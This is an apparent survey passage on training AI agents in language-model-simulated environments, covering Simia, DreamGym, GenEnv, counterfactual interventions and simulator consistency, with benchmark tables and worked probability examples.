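Training agents to follow instructions requires thousands of different tasks. Li, Inan and colleagues took their tasks from existing collections. A language model can also write new tasks, usually as variations on a few examples.

In a real environment, someone has to check that each new task is possible, because an agent cannot return the blue kettle from order 512 if the order contains no kettle. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this checking among the main difficulties of enlarging a set of tasks. Its simulator, DreamGym, can avoid much of the checking because it generates the order when the agent looks it up, with the instruction in its prompt, and so can include the kettle. But if the simulator always includes the kettle, the agent gets no practice at noticing when a customer asks for something impossible.

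### When the same model judges success

Scoring is also harder in a simulated world. *OfficeBench* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks that involve several applications, has a custom evaluation function for every task. These functions can check, for example, whether a meeting is in the calendar. A simulated office has no actual calendar, so a function could only check the transcript for the simulator's statement that it had added the meeting.

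Li, Inan and colleagues use o4-mini both to simulate the environment and to judge each rollout when it ends. As judge, it receives the whole transcript and returns its reasoning, the main evidence and a verdict. For office tasks, the researchers prompt it not to accept the agent's own claim to have finished. In customer service, a rollout fails if the agent breaks the company's policy or formats a tool call wrongly, even if the customer gets what they wanted.

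An advantage of using one model as both simulator and judge is that the judge is unlikely to fail an agent for relying on the simulator's output. But the simulator and judge also share errors. Suppose the agent books a meeting with a date format that the real calendar would reject, and the simulator returns a success message. The judge would then count the booking as successful. A different judge model would probably do the same, because the false message is in the transcript. It might do better when the simulator's model has learned something false, such as the wrong refund rules for an airline's fares.

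A judge's errors do less harm if they are random. If the judge passes a fraction f of failed rollouts and fails a fraction m of successful ones, a successful rollout still earns 1 − f − m more reward on average than a failed one. With both at 10%, the difference is 0.8, so the agent learns more slowly but in the right direction. Errors that depend on the agent's behaviour are worse, because training then reinforces whatever behaviour the judge wrongly passes. Li, Inan and colleagues do not report comparing their judge's verdicts on transcripts from the real OfficeBench with those of the benchmark's own evaluation functions, which would have let them estimate f and m.

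### Simulated and real practice at office work

Their experiment is still valuable because it trained the same agent in both kinds of environment. The system, Simia, starts with supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 trajectories that language models wrote from 76 recorded tasks. Each recorded task uses one office application, but most of the new trajectories are aimed at work across several. Li, Wang and colleagues note that a single model plays the user, the agent and the environment in these trajectories. The agent therefore learns partly by copying the actions of a stronger model, so its improvement at this stage isn't a clean test of the simulated environment.

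Reinforcement learning is a better test because the agent chooses its own actions. Li, Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, then trained it with GRPO for 64 steps on tasks that need one application. They used either the real OfficeBench environment or o4-mini as both simulator and judge. They then tested the agents in the real environment on tasks that need two or three applications.

| Agent | Two applications | Three applications |
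|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then GRPO in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then GRPO in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulator-trained agent scored slightly higher in both columns. Li, Inan and colleagues don't state the number of test tasks, but nearly all their percentages fit 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks, so the gaps of 3.9 and 5.9 points amount to about two and three tasks. Each score has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. The simulator-trained agent also led on three-application tasks throughout training, but checkpoints from a single run are not independent evidence. The results suggest that simulated practice worked about as well as real practice here. Even the gain over supervised fine-tuning is only about four tasks in each column.

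Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the simulator's lead to more informative error messages. In their example, when the agent failed to schedule an event, the real environment returned a short, fixed message. The simulator's message said that the event overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent changed its plan and earned the reward. This could well help with GRPO, since an agent that recovers from an error adds a success to a group of rollouts that would otherwise all fail. But the explanation rests on this one case, and the judge may also have scored rollouts differently from the real environment. Training a third agent in the real environment with rewritten error messages would separate the two explanations.

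The prompt for the office simulator also has a place for the task's testbed data, although Li, Inan and colleagues present Simia as a way to simulate environments without access to their underlying data. The comparison therefore concerns a simulator with information about the task's files, and a simulator that had to invent those files might do worse.

In the customer service experiment, the simulator received only the company's policy, one reference conversation and the history so far. It wrote both the customer's messages and the tool outputs. Training with this simulator raised the average score on τ²-bench from 49.3% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 40.1% to 42.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment had no agent trained in the real environment for comparison, because even the standard form of τ²-bench requires a simulated customer.

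### Building a simulator from recordings

Simia relies on a strong general model for its replies. DreamGym uses a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on recordings of the real environment. A stronger model first explained why the action in each recorded step led to its result, and the simulator learned to produce both the explanation and the result. The simulator works with simplified text, so for an online shop it generates a clean list of products and buttons without the HTML code.

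At each step, the simulator receives the instruction, the history and a few similar steps from a store of past experience, which Chen and colleagues call a replay buffer. It then generates the next observation and the reward. The buffer starts with real recordings and grows as the agent practises. Retrieval gives the simulator relevant facts about the environment, but a false reply can also enter the buffer and influence later ones. On balance the buffer helped, as removing it reduced success from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena. Removing the simulator's reasoning reduced success more, to 55.8% and 7.3%.

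Chen and colleagues trained three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the success rate averaged across the agents, and "real steps" includes only the steps used to train the agent.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on recordings | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
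| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then in the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The zero in the third row excludes the real data used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues used between 3,600 and 5,200 real trajectories per environment. At roughly ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps, about half of what the agents in the second row used. Much of this data already existed in public collections, so it was easier to obtain than new interaction data. When trained on only 10,000 recorded steps, the 8-billion-parameter simulator could still train a WebShop agent to over 50% success.

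In some environments but not others, the recordings help the agent more when used in a simulator than when used as examples. On WebShop, agents trained in DreamGym succeeded nearly twice as often as agents trained by supervised fine-tuning. On ALFWorld, the two methods did about equally well, and the simulator gave an advantage only after the agent also practised in the real game.

Chen and colleagues write that agents trained purely in DreamGym exceed 30% success on WebArena, but the success rates they report range from 9.1% to 14.5%. Their abstract's claim that DreamGym beats other methods by over 30% is true only as a relative improvement. The real environment was also a weak baseline, because the researchers could run only four copies of the websites at a time and had to restart them by hand, some rollouts failed to execute, and the benchmark scored some tasks wrongly. DreamGym cut training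 time and computing to between a third and a fifth of what the real sites needed. These results support using a simulator where real practice is slow and unreliable, but they don't show that agents learn more from a simulated website than from a well-run copy of the real one.

The last row shows the most encouraging result for practical use. A short period of real training after DreamGym beat training on 80,000 real steps in 15 of the 18 comparisons across GRPO and PPO, and fell only slightly short in the other three. An agent can apparently learn the general structure of a task in simulation and correct the details afterwards.

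### What DreamGym's guarantee requires

Chen and colleagues also prove that improvement in a simulator carries over to the real environment if the simulator is accurate enough. When training changes the policy from π to π′, the real improvement satisfies

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ Δ_sim − 4γV_max δ/(1 − γ)² − 2[ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

The first term, Δ_sim, is the improvement estimated in the simulator. The second penalizes changing the policy too much at once, where δ limits the change in any state, R_max is the largest possible reward per step and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). The third penalizes the simulator's errors. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any state and action. ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

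The proof writes the real improvement as the simulated improvement plus the gap between real and simulated performance for the new policy, minus the same gap for the old one. Each gap is at most the expression in square brackets, and having two gaps gives the factor of 2. The ε_P term is divided by (1 − γ)² because an error in one transition also affects everything that follows it.

For realistic values, the bound guarantees very little. With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and no error in the simulated rewards (ε_R = 0), the penalty for the simulator's errors is 360 · ε_P. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, no policy can improve by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε_P is below about 0.3%. In the earlier example, where 70% of real cupboards contain a mug but every simulated one does, ε_P is at least 30%.

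Chen and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a simulator needs accurate rewards and plausible transitions rather than strict fidelity. That is right about surface detail, because the comparison uses simplified text that omits the HTML code. But the transition error, ε_P, covers every fact that remains in the text and is the worst case over all states and actions. They say that the reward and transition errors can both be very small in practice, but their only direct evaluation of the simulator had GPT-4o rate 100 trajectories on a scale from 0 to 2, which does not measure either error. DreamGym's agents succeeded in experiments, but the theorem does not explain why.

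### Matching tasks to the agent's ability

GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are identical, so useful tasks are those that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. DreamGym identifies these tasks by the variance of the rewards in a group. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The simulator then generates harder variations of the high-variance tasks, with a fixed limit to keep them from displacing the original ones. Without new tasks, the success rate fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena.

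*GenEnv* goes further and trains the model that writes the tasks. This model is a simulator only in a loose sense, because it generates whole tasks, with their context and the means to check an answer, and does not reply to the agent step by step. It writes n variations of a task and the agent attempts them. If the agent succeeds at a fraction p̂, the task writer's reward is

R_env = exp(−c(p̂ − α)²)

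Here α is the target success rate, set at 0.5, and c controls how sharply the reward falls on either side. With c = 10, a batch that the agent solves half the time gets a reward of 1, a batch it solves 90% of the time gets 0.20, and one it always or never solves gets 0.08. The training program then fine-tunes the task writer on its own output, giving more weight to tasks with higher rewards and discarding every batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target. With c = 10, the weights of the remaining batches differ by at most about 10%, so the selection of tasks would depend mostly on this cutoff.

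The agent trains with GRPO at the same time. It earns full reward when a structured answer, such as a tool call, matches the target exactly, and partial reward for free text that resembles the reference answer. Neither check requires a judge to interpret a transcript. But if the task writer also supplies the reference answer, a mistake in that answer teaches the agent the wrong thing.

The theoretical argument for aiming at 50% is that the expected squared size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p). The proof concerns a plain policy gradient method that subtracts the average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same total squared advantage, G, whether it has one success or many. What remains is the chance that a group is mixed at all:

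1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each rollout of a task, the chance that four rollouts include both a success and a failure is 88% at p = 0.5 but only 34% at p = 0.1. With sixteen rollouts, the chance at p = 0.1 rises to 81%. Matching task difficulty to the agent should therefore matter most when computing power limits the number of attempts per task.

In the experiments, the agent and the task writer both started as Qwen2.5-7B. The agent's score rose from 14.2% to 54.5% on ALFWorld, from 7.0% to 41.8% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and from 61.6% to 79.1% on API-Bank, another test of tool use. It rose less on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions (68.0% to 76.0%), and on TravelPlanner (14.3% to 16.6%). The evaluation split ALFWorld tasks into single steps and scored each turn of the function-calling tasks separately, so an agent could make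 the two largest gains without being able to finish a long task. For the same reason, the ALFWorld figure isn't comparable with DreamGym's. The agent also trained on ordinary benchmark data, which accounts for an unknown part of the improvement.

The control experiments isolate the effect of difficulty better. On validation tasks from the function-calling benchmark, the full system scored 12.3% higher than a version whose task writer produced new tasks but received no training. It also scored 0.458, against 0.438 for an agent trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. That fixed set was about 3.3 times the size of the original training set. During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 14% to between 40% and 60% and mostly stayed there. Its answers grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth round, which suggests that the tasks were getting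 harder as the agent improved, though longer answers are only a rough measure of difficulty.

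## Changing the simulated world: interventions and counterfactual questions

An experimenter can change a simulated world by editing its text. If the prompt lists booking QX7M2K as basic economy, the experimenter can change those two words to "flexible ticket" and see whether the agent still refuses the refund. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that people can read, edit and check the output of a text world model, unlike the output of models that predict pixels or internal codes. An experimenter could make five kinds of change in the airline example.

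| What changes | Example | Where the edit goes |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The booking is a flexible ticket | Initial state |
| A rule | Basic economy is refundable for a week | Task description |
| A past event | The agent's first lookup failed | History |
| The instruction | Settle the request without a human colleague | The agent's prompt |
| Another character | The customer has already complained twice | The customer's description |

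Changing the instruction can also influence the simulator's replies, so an experimenter who wants to see only its effect on the agent has to leave the simulator's prompt unchanged. If the experimenter instead edits turn 3 of the history but keeps turns 4 to 10, those later turns still reflect the old turn 3. The usual solution is to delete everything after the edit and let the agent and the simulator continue from there.

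The same operation lets an experimenter branch a rollout by copying the transcript up to some step and continuing the copy with a different action. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a memory system for language agents, branches when an action fails. It generates up to four versions of the action, each with one part changed, such as a condition in a database query, and runs each through a checking program. Because a program does the checking, any difference in the result normally comes from the edit.

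Branches are harder to compare when a language model writes the replies. *From Word to World* (2025) notes that the true state of a text environment contains more than the agent is told, so restoring a conventional environment requires a saved copy of its data. A language model simulator can continue from the prompt and history alone, but details they don't specify, such as the mug's location, can differ between branches even if the agent acts identically in both. The experimenter can either fix such details in the initial state or run each branch many times and compare averages.

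### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Suppose 10% of people are electricians. When the lights fail, 90% of electricians and 1% of other people open the electrical panel. With the panel open, electricians repair the fault 90% of the time and other people 20% of the time.

If we see someone open the panel, that person is probably an electrician. The probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) ≈ 91%, so we should expect the repair to succeed. If we instead pick a person at random and make them open the panel, their opening it tells us nothing about their trade. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks an action that someone has set from outside:

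P(success | open) = 0.909 × 0.90 + 0.091 × 0.20 ≈ 84%

P(success | do(open)) = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27%

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose someone left the panel shut, and we ask whether they would have repaired the fault had they opened it. Pearl's method has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to infer the hidden facts: only 1.1% of the people who leave the panel shut are electricians. Action sets the panel to open without changing those facts. Prediction then works out the result:

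P(success_open | left shut) = 0.011 × 0.90 + 0.989 × 0.20 ≈ 21%

The same act therefore has three different chances of success, depending on the question. An experimenter needs the 27% figure to learn what an action does, but needs a counterfactual to learn whether a particular agent missed an opportunity.

### Why text prediction can give the wrong answer

A model trained to predict text learns which statements tend to occur together. If its training text matched the statistics above, 84% of the people described as opening a panel would go on to fix the lights. When an experimenter types "Dana opens the panel", the model would therefore predict an 84% chance that Dana fixes the lights, even though the experimenter chose her without regard to her trade.

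*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this kind of error a delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data comes from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and their results learns that opening a box yields a prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

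The prize's location is a confounder, which means a hidden fact that affects both the action and its result. Writing θ for this fact, a for the action and o for the observation, the two predictions are

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ)

They differ only in the last factor. Ortega and colleagues address the problem by treating the system's own actions as interventions, so an action is never evidence about θ, but its results still are. If we make Dana open the panel and she fixes the lights, the chance that she is an electrician rises from 10% to 33%. If the model also counts her opening the panel as evidence, the chance rises to 98%, and the model may go on to describe her van and tools.

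The ideal simulator q* from the beginning of this report already follows this rule for the latest action, because its belief about the hidden state, b(s | g, hₜ), does not depend on aₜ. Fine-tuning on recordings produces such a simulator only if the recorded actions carried no extra information about the hidden state. This condition roughly holds when the recorded agent saw nothing beyond the transcript, and for the crawlers that clicked at random to collect WebWorld's data. It fails for most human writing, because people act on things they never write down. It also fails when developers keep only successful rollouts. In such data, an agent that clicks "buy" almost always finds the item in stock, which may be another reason WebWorld's predictions are overly optimistic.

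Text statistics alone are not enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. Ortega and colleagues stress that one also has to know what causes what. For example, if choosing a box caused the prize to appear in it, predicting a prize from either box would be correct. They report that supervised training can teach a model to condition, using factual error signals, or to intervene, using counterfactual ones.

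A simpler option for an experimenter who can only write prompts is to state the hidden fact before the action. If 10 of 100 prompts state that Dana is an electrician and 90 state that she is not, a simulator that reproduces the two success rates will average 27%. Opening the panel then reveals nothing about her trade, because the prompt has already stated it. This works only for hidden facts the experimenter thinks of.

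### When the treatment changes the simulated person

Many simulated environments include a person, such as the customer in the airline example, and a developer may want to know which of two agents serves that person better. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that such an experiment is really an observational study. In their example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model plays him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. If the man is happier with one coach, it could be because the coach is better or because that version of the man is easier to please.

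In a randomised trial, the man's fitness is determined before he meets either coach, but in the simulation the model fills it in afterwards, from a text that includes the coach's words. L denotes the traits in the prompt, X all the person's traits and A the treatment. A real trial averages over P(X | L) in both groups, while the simulated one averages over P(X | A, L), which can differ between the groups. Lin and colleagues show that the measured effect equals the true effect plus a selection bias, which can be positive or negative.

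They detect the problem with negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not affect. A film recommendation cannot change a viewer's race, so if the simulated viewers' reported race depends on the recommendation, the treatment has changed who is being simulated. They measure the change as the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of answers, which is 0.15 if 60% of one group and 75% of the other answer yes. They ask each control question in a separate branch of the conversation so that it cannot influence the answer to the main question.

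Lin and colleagues tested six models, starting each simulated person with only an age and a sex. In a survey, the person read an argument for or against making border security a priority, then gave an opinion on illegal immigration. In two further experiments, the person talked to an agent that praised or disparaged a book or a film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The experiments used 100 simulated people with 30 trials each, except those with Gemini 3 Flash, which used 10 people with 5 trials each.

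The paper describes the resulting shifts as substantial but shows their size only in graphs, which are easy to misread because the distance comes out above zero even when nothing has changed. For a question that a simulated person answers yes half the time, 30 trials per treatment would produce an average distance of about 0.10 by chance, and 5 trials about 0.25. Some of the controls are also imperfect, since a political argument could affect which party a real person names, though not their race.

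Lin and colleagues attribute the shifts to the models' skill at inferring unstated context. The two smallest and oldest models shifted very little in the film experiment, which fits this explanation. But in the survey, one of them, Gemma-3-4B, shifted more than any other model.

Their correction gives the simulated people more fixed traits. After the treatment, they ask both groups for a trait such as income, pick one answer at random from the pooled answers, and write it into the prompt for both groups. They then repeat the experiment, adding two traits at a time. In the survey, the distance between the groups fell overall, but for several models it initially rose as region, income, education and marital status were added. Questions related to the topic, such as whether the person's industry often employs immigrants, worked better. With the recommendation agents, the correction helped many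 models but made little difference to GPT-OSS-20B. The measured effect of the treatment changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that the original estimates were biased.

The pooling can introduce its own bias. In the electrician example, electricians make up 91% of the people who open the panel and 1% of those who leave it shut. Drawing equally from the two groups would give a population that is 46% electricians. If all these people were made to open the panel, 52% would succeed, when the correct figure is 27%. The two groups would match each other but not the population the experimenter wanted to study. Asking for the trait before the prompt mentions the treatment would avoid this.

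*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which examines language models as subjects in psychology, warns that fixing a detail in the prompt also draws attention to it. In a pricing study, for example, a simulated shopper who has just read the competitors' prices may give them more weight than a real shopper would. The wording of the treatment matters too, because an "angry customer" could be one who writes in capitals, threatens to leave or sends one curt sentence. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the effect of such a treatment is undefined until the experimenter specifies the wording or shows that the result holds across many wordings.

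### Replaying a rollout with the same luck

Rollouts also depend on chance, so a counterfactual has to keep the random events of the original rollout the same. For example, if an agent failed because the network happened to be slow, we want to know whether another action would have worked on the same slow network.

For a language model, luck is the random choice of each token. One way to sample a token is to draw a random number U_v from the Gumbel distribution for every token v in the vocabulary and pick

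argmax_v (log P_v + U_v)

where P_v is the model's probability for that token. This produces each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. A developer who saves the random numbers can edit the prompt and run the model again with the same numbers, so the text changes only where the edit shifted the probabilities enough to matter.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that configures a mobile network. An operator gives an instruction, the agent chooses settings, the network responds, and the agent writes a report. The operator then asks what the report would have been after a different instruction. The agent's random numbers are recorded, but the network's random conditions, such as fluctuations in the signal, are not. In the abduction step, a neural network infers these conditions from the mobile network's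 measured performance. A simplified simulator, written as a conventional program, then replays the episode under the inferred conditions with the new settings.

The "real" network in the experiment was a more detailed program, so the researchers could find the true answer by rerunning it with the same random seed. The table shows the average error over 100 test cases.

| Method | Error in data rate | Error in delay |
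|---|---|---|
| Replay in the simulator under inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| New run of the real network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| New run of the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Although the replay used a cruder model of the network, it came closer to the truth than a new run of the real one, because random events turn out differently in a new run. GPT-4, as judge, chose the replay's report as closest to the true report in 92 of the 100 cases. The errors grew as the simulator became less realistic.

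Farzaneh and colleagues' method can also produce a set of reports and guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that at least one is usually close to the truth. But setting it up requires true counterfactual answers, which can be obtained only by rerunning the environment with the same random events, something that is possible with a program but not with a working mobile network.

Sometimes a much simpler method is enough. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat in an unseen current. If the boat ended up three metres left of where the model predicted, it would probably have ended up about three metres left on another heading too. So the method takes the observed outcome and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. In four simulators that the model observed through images, this raised the share of variation explained from 38–46% to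 86–96%. The method requires subtracting one outcome from another, which makes sense for positions but not for most text.

### Why the same random numbers are not enough

Saved random numbers are tied to tokens, whose meaning depends on context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. We then ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the random numbers makes option 2 more likely, because they favoured the token "2". The method therefore treats the agent's decision to hide from the bear as evidence that it would face the lion.

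When an LLM simulator replays an episode with a different action, it may also change things that the action could not have affected. Suppose the simulator put a mug in the cupboard, and we ask what would have happened if the agent had gone to the sink first. The simulator now describes the cupboard later in the text and uses different random numbers, so the mug may be gone, even though going to the sink could not have moved it.

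Pona and colleagues base the counterfactual on the meaning of the action. They classify the observed action, for example as cautious, infer from this how the agent would behave in the new situation, and then raise the probability of actions in the matching category. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works with models that are available only as a service.

In one test, they altered GPT-2 XL to write biographies of women instead of men and checked whether the most likely profession stayed the same. It changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method. In a test on the emotion of Reddit comments, the rates were 32% and 2% for GPT-2 XL, and 37% and 5% for a small Llama model. When another language model devised the categories, the Reddit rates rose to 54% and 27% for GPT-2 XL, and 67% and 41% for Llama.

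These results show that the method works as its designers intended, but not that its counterfactuals are correct. A program that copied the original profession would score perfectly. The tests also concern what an agent or a writer would have done. An experimenter who applied the method to a simulator would have to choose which facts to preserve, such as the location of the mug.

Two world models can predict the same result for every intervention but different counterfactual outcomes, a problem that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) raises for all world models. Suppose an agent can use either of two search queries, and each finds the right document half the time. In one possible world, half the documents are missing from the index, and either query finds the rest. In another, every document is in the index, but only one of the two queries finds it. If one query fails, the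 other would also have failed in the first world but would have succeeded in the second. Fresh rollouts with one query each cannot distinguish these worlds, since each query succeeds half the time in both. A replay with saved random numbers still produces an answer, but that answer depends on the sampling method. The paper recommends reporting a range of outcomes when nobody can verify the underlying assumptions.

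An experimenter could also ask the simulator what would have happened. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested this kind of reasoning on computer programs. Reasoning models, including the o4-mini that served as the simulator in Simia, were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of an intervention, but got less than half the answers right when they first had to infer hidden values from what the program had done. Longer answers also had gaps in the causal story and drifted from the premise when *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) put 220 open-ended what-if questions to language models.

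### Do altered rules hold?

Changing a rule is harder than changing a fact, because a rule has consequences throughout the simulated world. If water boils at 50 °C at sea level, pasta takes longer to cook and a boiling kettle makes weak tea. A simulator might give the new boiling point correctly and still describe pasta as ready in ten minutes.

Older models struggled even with a simple change. In *Can You Follow Me?*, Yang and Ettinger (2023) had ChatGPT track ten boxes and ten keys. With normal instructions in ordinary words, it gave the complete state correctly 22% to 36% of the time. When the instructions swapped the meanings of "True" and "False", accuracy fell to 2% to 6%. Replacing the names of the boxes, keys and properties with random strings raised accuracy to 12% to 19%, which suggests that the familiar words had been triggering their usual meanings.

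Newer models still make these errors. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives examples of fine-tuned models that ignore an explicitly changed rule and solve the standard version of the problem from memory. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on scenarios that break real-world expectations but are easy for people. Models failed especially badly when the altered rules changed how points are scored, which is worrying for a simulator that also writes the rewards. Adding worked examples to the prompt unexpectedly made performance worse.

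In the most recent measurements, *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, on discovering scientific laws from data. Some laws were classics, and others came from papers published after the models' training data ended. Each law also had an altered version. The models had to find the exact formula from a fixed set of four experiments.

| Laws | Original version | Altered version |
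|---|---|---|
| Classic | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recently published | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar knowledge hinders the models. Letting the models choose their own experiments raised the best score to 16.7% on altered recent laws, but only to 1.7% on altered classic laws. However, four experiments provide very little evidence for an exact formula, so the models may have recalled the original classic laws from memory, which they couldn't do for the altered versions. That would explain much of the drop in scores between the two, even if the models weren't resisting new evidence.

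A simulator's task is easier in one respect, because the prompt states the altered rule and the model only has to apply it. But the model has to apply the rule throughout the rollout, including to consequences the prompt doesn't mention. An experimenter can check this by branching the same rollout with and without the new rule and comparing those consequences. For example, if the prompt changes the boiling point of water but pasta takes just as long to cook in both branches, the simulator has not applied the change to cooking, and an agent that practises there will learn to cook in ordinary water.

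## Whether the simulated world stays consistent

A language model simulator must keep both ordinary facts and altered rules consistent, even though it usually has to infer the current state from the text again at every step.

### How a simulator loses track

Suppose the customer service agent looks up booking QX7M2K, cancels it and looks it up again. The second reply might give a different customer's name, contradicting text still in the simulator's history. Or it might give the right name but list the flight as active, because the simulator failed to keep track of the cancellation. A less obvious inconsistency arises when the simulator never fixed the value of something the agent could not yet see.

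Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game of twenty questions as an example in *Role Play with Large Language Models*. A language model claims to have thought of an object, and a player narrows it down with yes-or-no questions. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. This can happen because the model did not pick an object at the start, as a human player would, and had only ruled some objects out.

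As with the mug in the cupboard, this does no harm if every reply takes the earlier ones into account. Suppose a kitchen has exactly one mug, which is in the cupboard with probability 70%, in the dishwasher with probability 20% and on a shelf with probability 10%. Once the agent has found the cupboard empty, the probability for the dishwasher should rise to 67%. If the dishwasher is empty too, the mug must be on the shelf. A simulator that ignored its earlier replies and kept using 20% and 10% would generate no mug in 22% of searches of all three places, and two or more mugs in 20%. An agent that found no mug would then fail even if it had acted correctly, although each reply was plausible by itself.

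### An early test of GPT-4

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports the first quantitative test of a language model as a simulator. The test used 31 text games about common sense and elementary science. GPT-4 was given the complete state of a game, an action and, in most conditions, the rules, and had to predict the next state, including every object's properties. The test covered 2,954 steps, about half of which changed the game's state.

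Some changes follow directly from the action, and others from how the world works. If the agent turns on a tap, the tap is now on, and a cup in the sink also fills with water. GPT-4 predicted the first kind correctly at most 77.1% of the time and the second kind at most 49.7% of the time. When it had to predict both at once, its best score on steps that changed something was 59.9%. Its mistakes were concentrated in properties such as temperature, which take arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge to predict.

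If GPT-4 has a 59.9% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Wang and colleagues calculated this figure and concluded that GPT-4 was not yet a reliable simulator. They never ran a ten-step rollout, since every test started from the true state. The calculation also assumes that all ten actions change something, whereas agents spend many steps looking around.

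GPT-4 was much better at predicting the score and whether the game was over, which would supply the reward. It got both right in 92.1% of cases when given rules that a language model had written from the game's code, and in 61.5% without rules.

### Predicting one step in five environments

*From Word to World* (December 2025; revised, peer-reviewed version July 2026) tested whole rollouts. The researchers had GPT-4o act in real text environments, then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environments' replies. They collected 40,000 trajectories in each of three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, and used 160,000 existing single calls for StableToolBench. They kept both GPT-4o's successes and its failures, whereas WebWorld's developers filtered out many failed actions.

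The table shows how often a simulator's next reply, including its success signal, exactly matched the real one. The prompted columns give the best result among seven general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Environment | What the agent does | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
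| SciWorld | Experiments in a virtual laboratory | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Quests in a text adventure | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Single calls to web tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Adding more examples to the prompt did not close the gap. With 50 examples, GPT-4o reached 62.3% on SciWorld, and most of its gains across the environments came from the first 10 to 20. Fine-tuning helped so much partly because these environments use fixed phrases and formats, which a model can learn from recordings but has trouble guessing.

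Exact match is a strict standard. TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways, but only one counts as a match. In StableToolBench, the right answer is often a fact that can't be inferred from the prompt. For example, when asked for the identification codes of Japanese banks, the fine-tuned simulator returned "MUKAMAL BANK" with the code 01234567.

Measures of similar meaning have the opposite weakness. Given three examples, GPT-4o's WebShop replies scored 94.4 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations, but only 64.6% of them matched exactly. The researchers found that BERTScore could stay high even when a reply named the wrong product. This supports the earlier concern that a reward based on embedding similarity would miss a wrong fare class.

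### Replaying whole rollouts

To test longer interactions, the researchers had an agent attempt a task inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is

CR = (success rate of the replayed actions) / (agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment)

A ratio of 1 means that action sequences found in the simulator succeed as often as those the agent finds in the real environment. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent does better by practising in the simulator first. The table shows averages over seven agents with the Qwen simulator.

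| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
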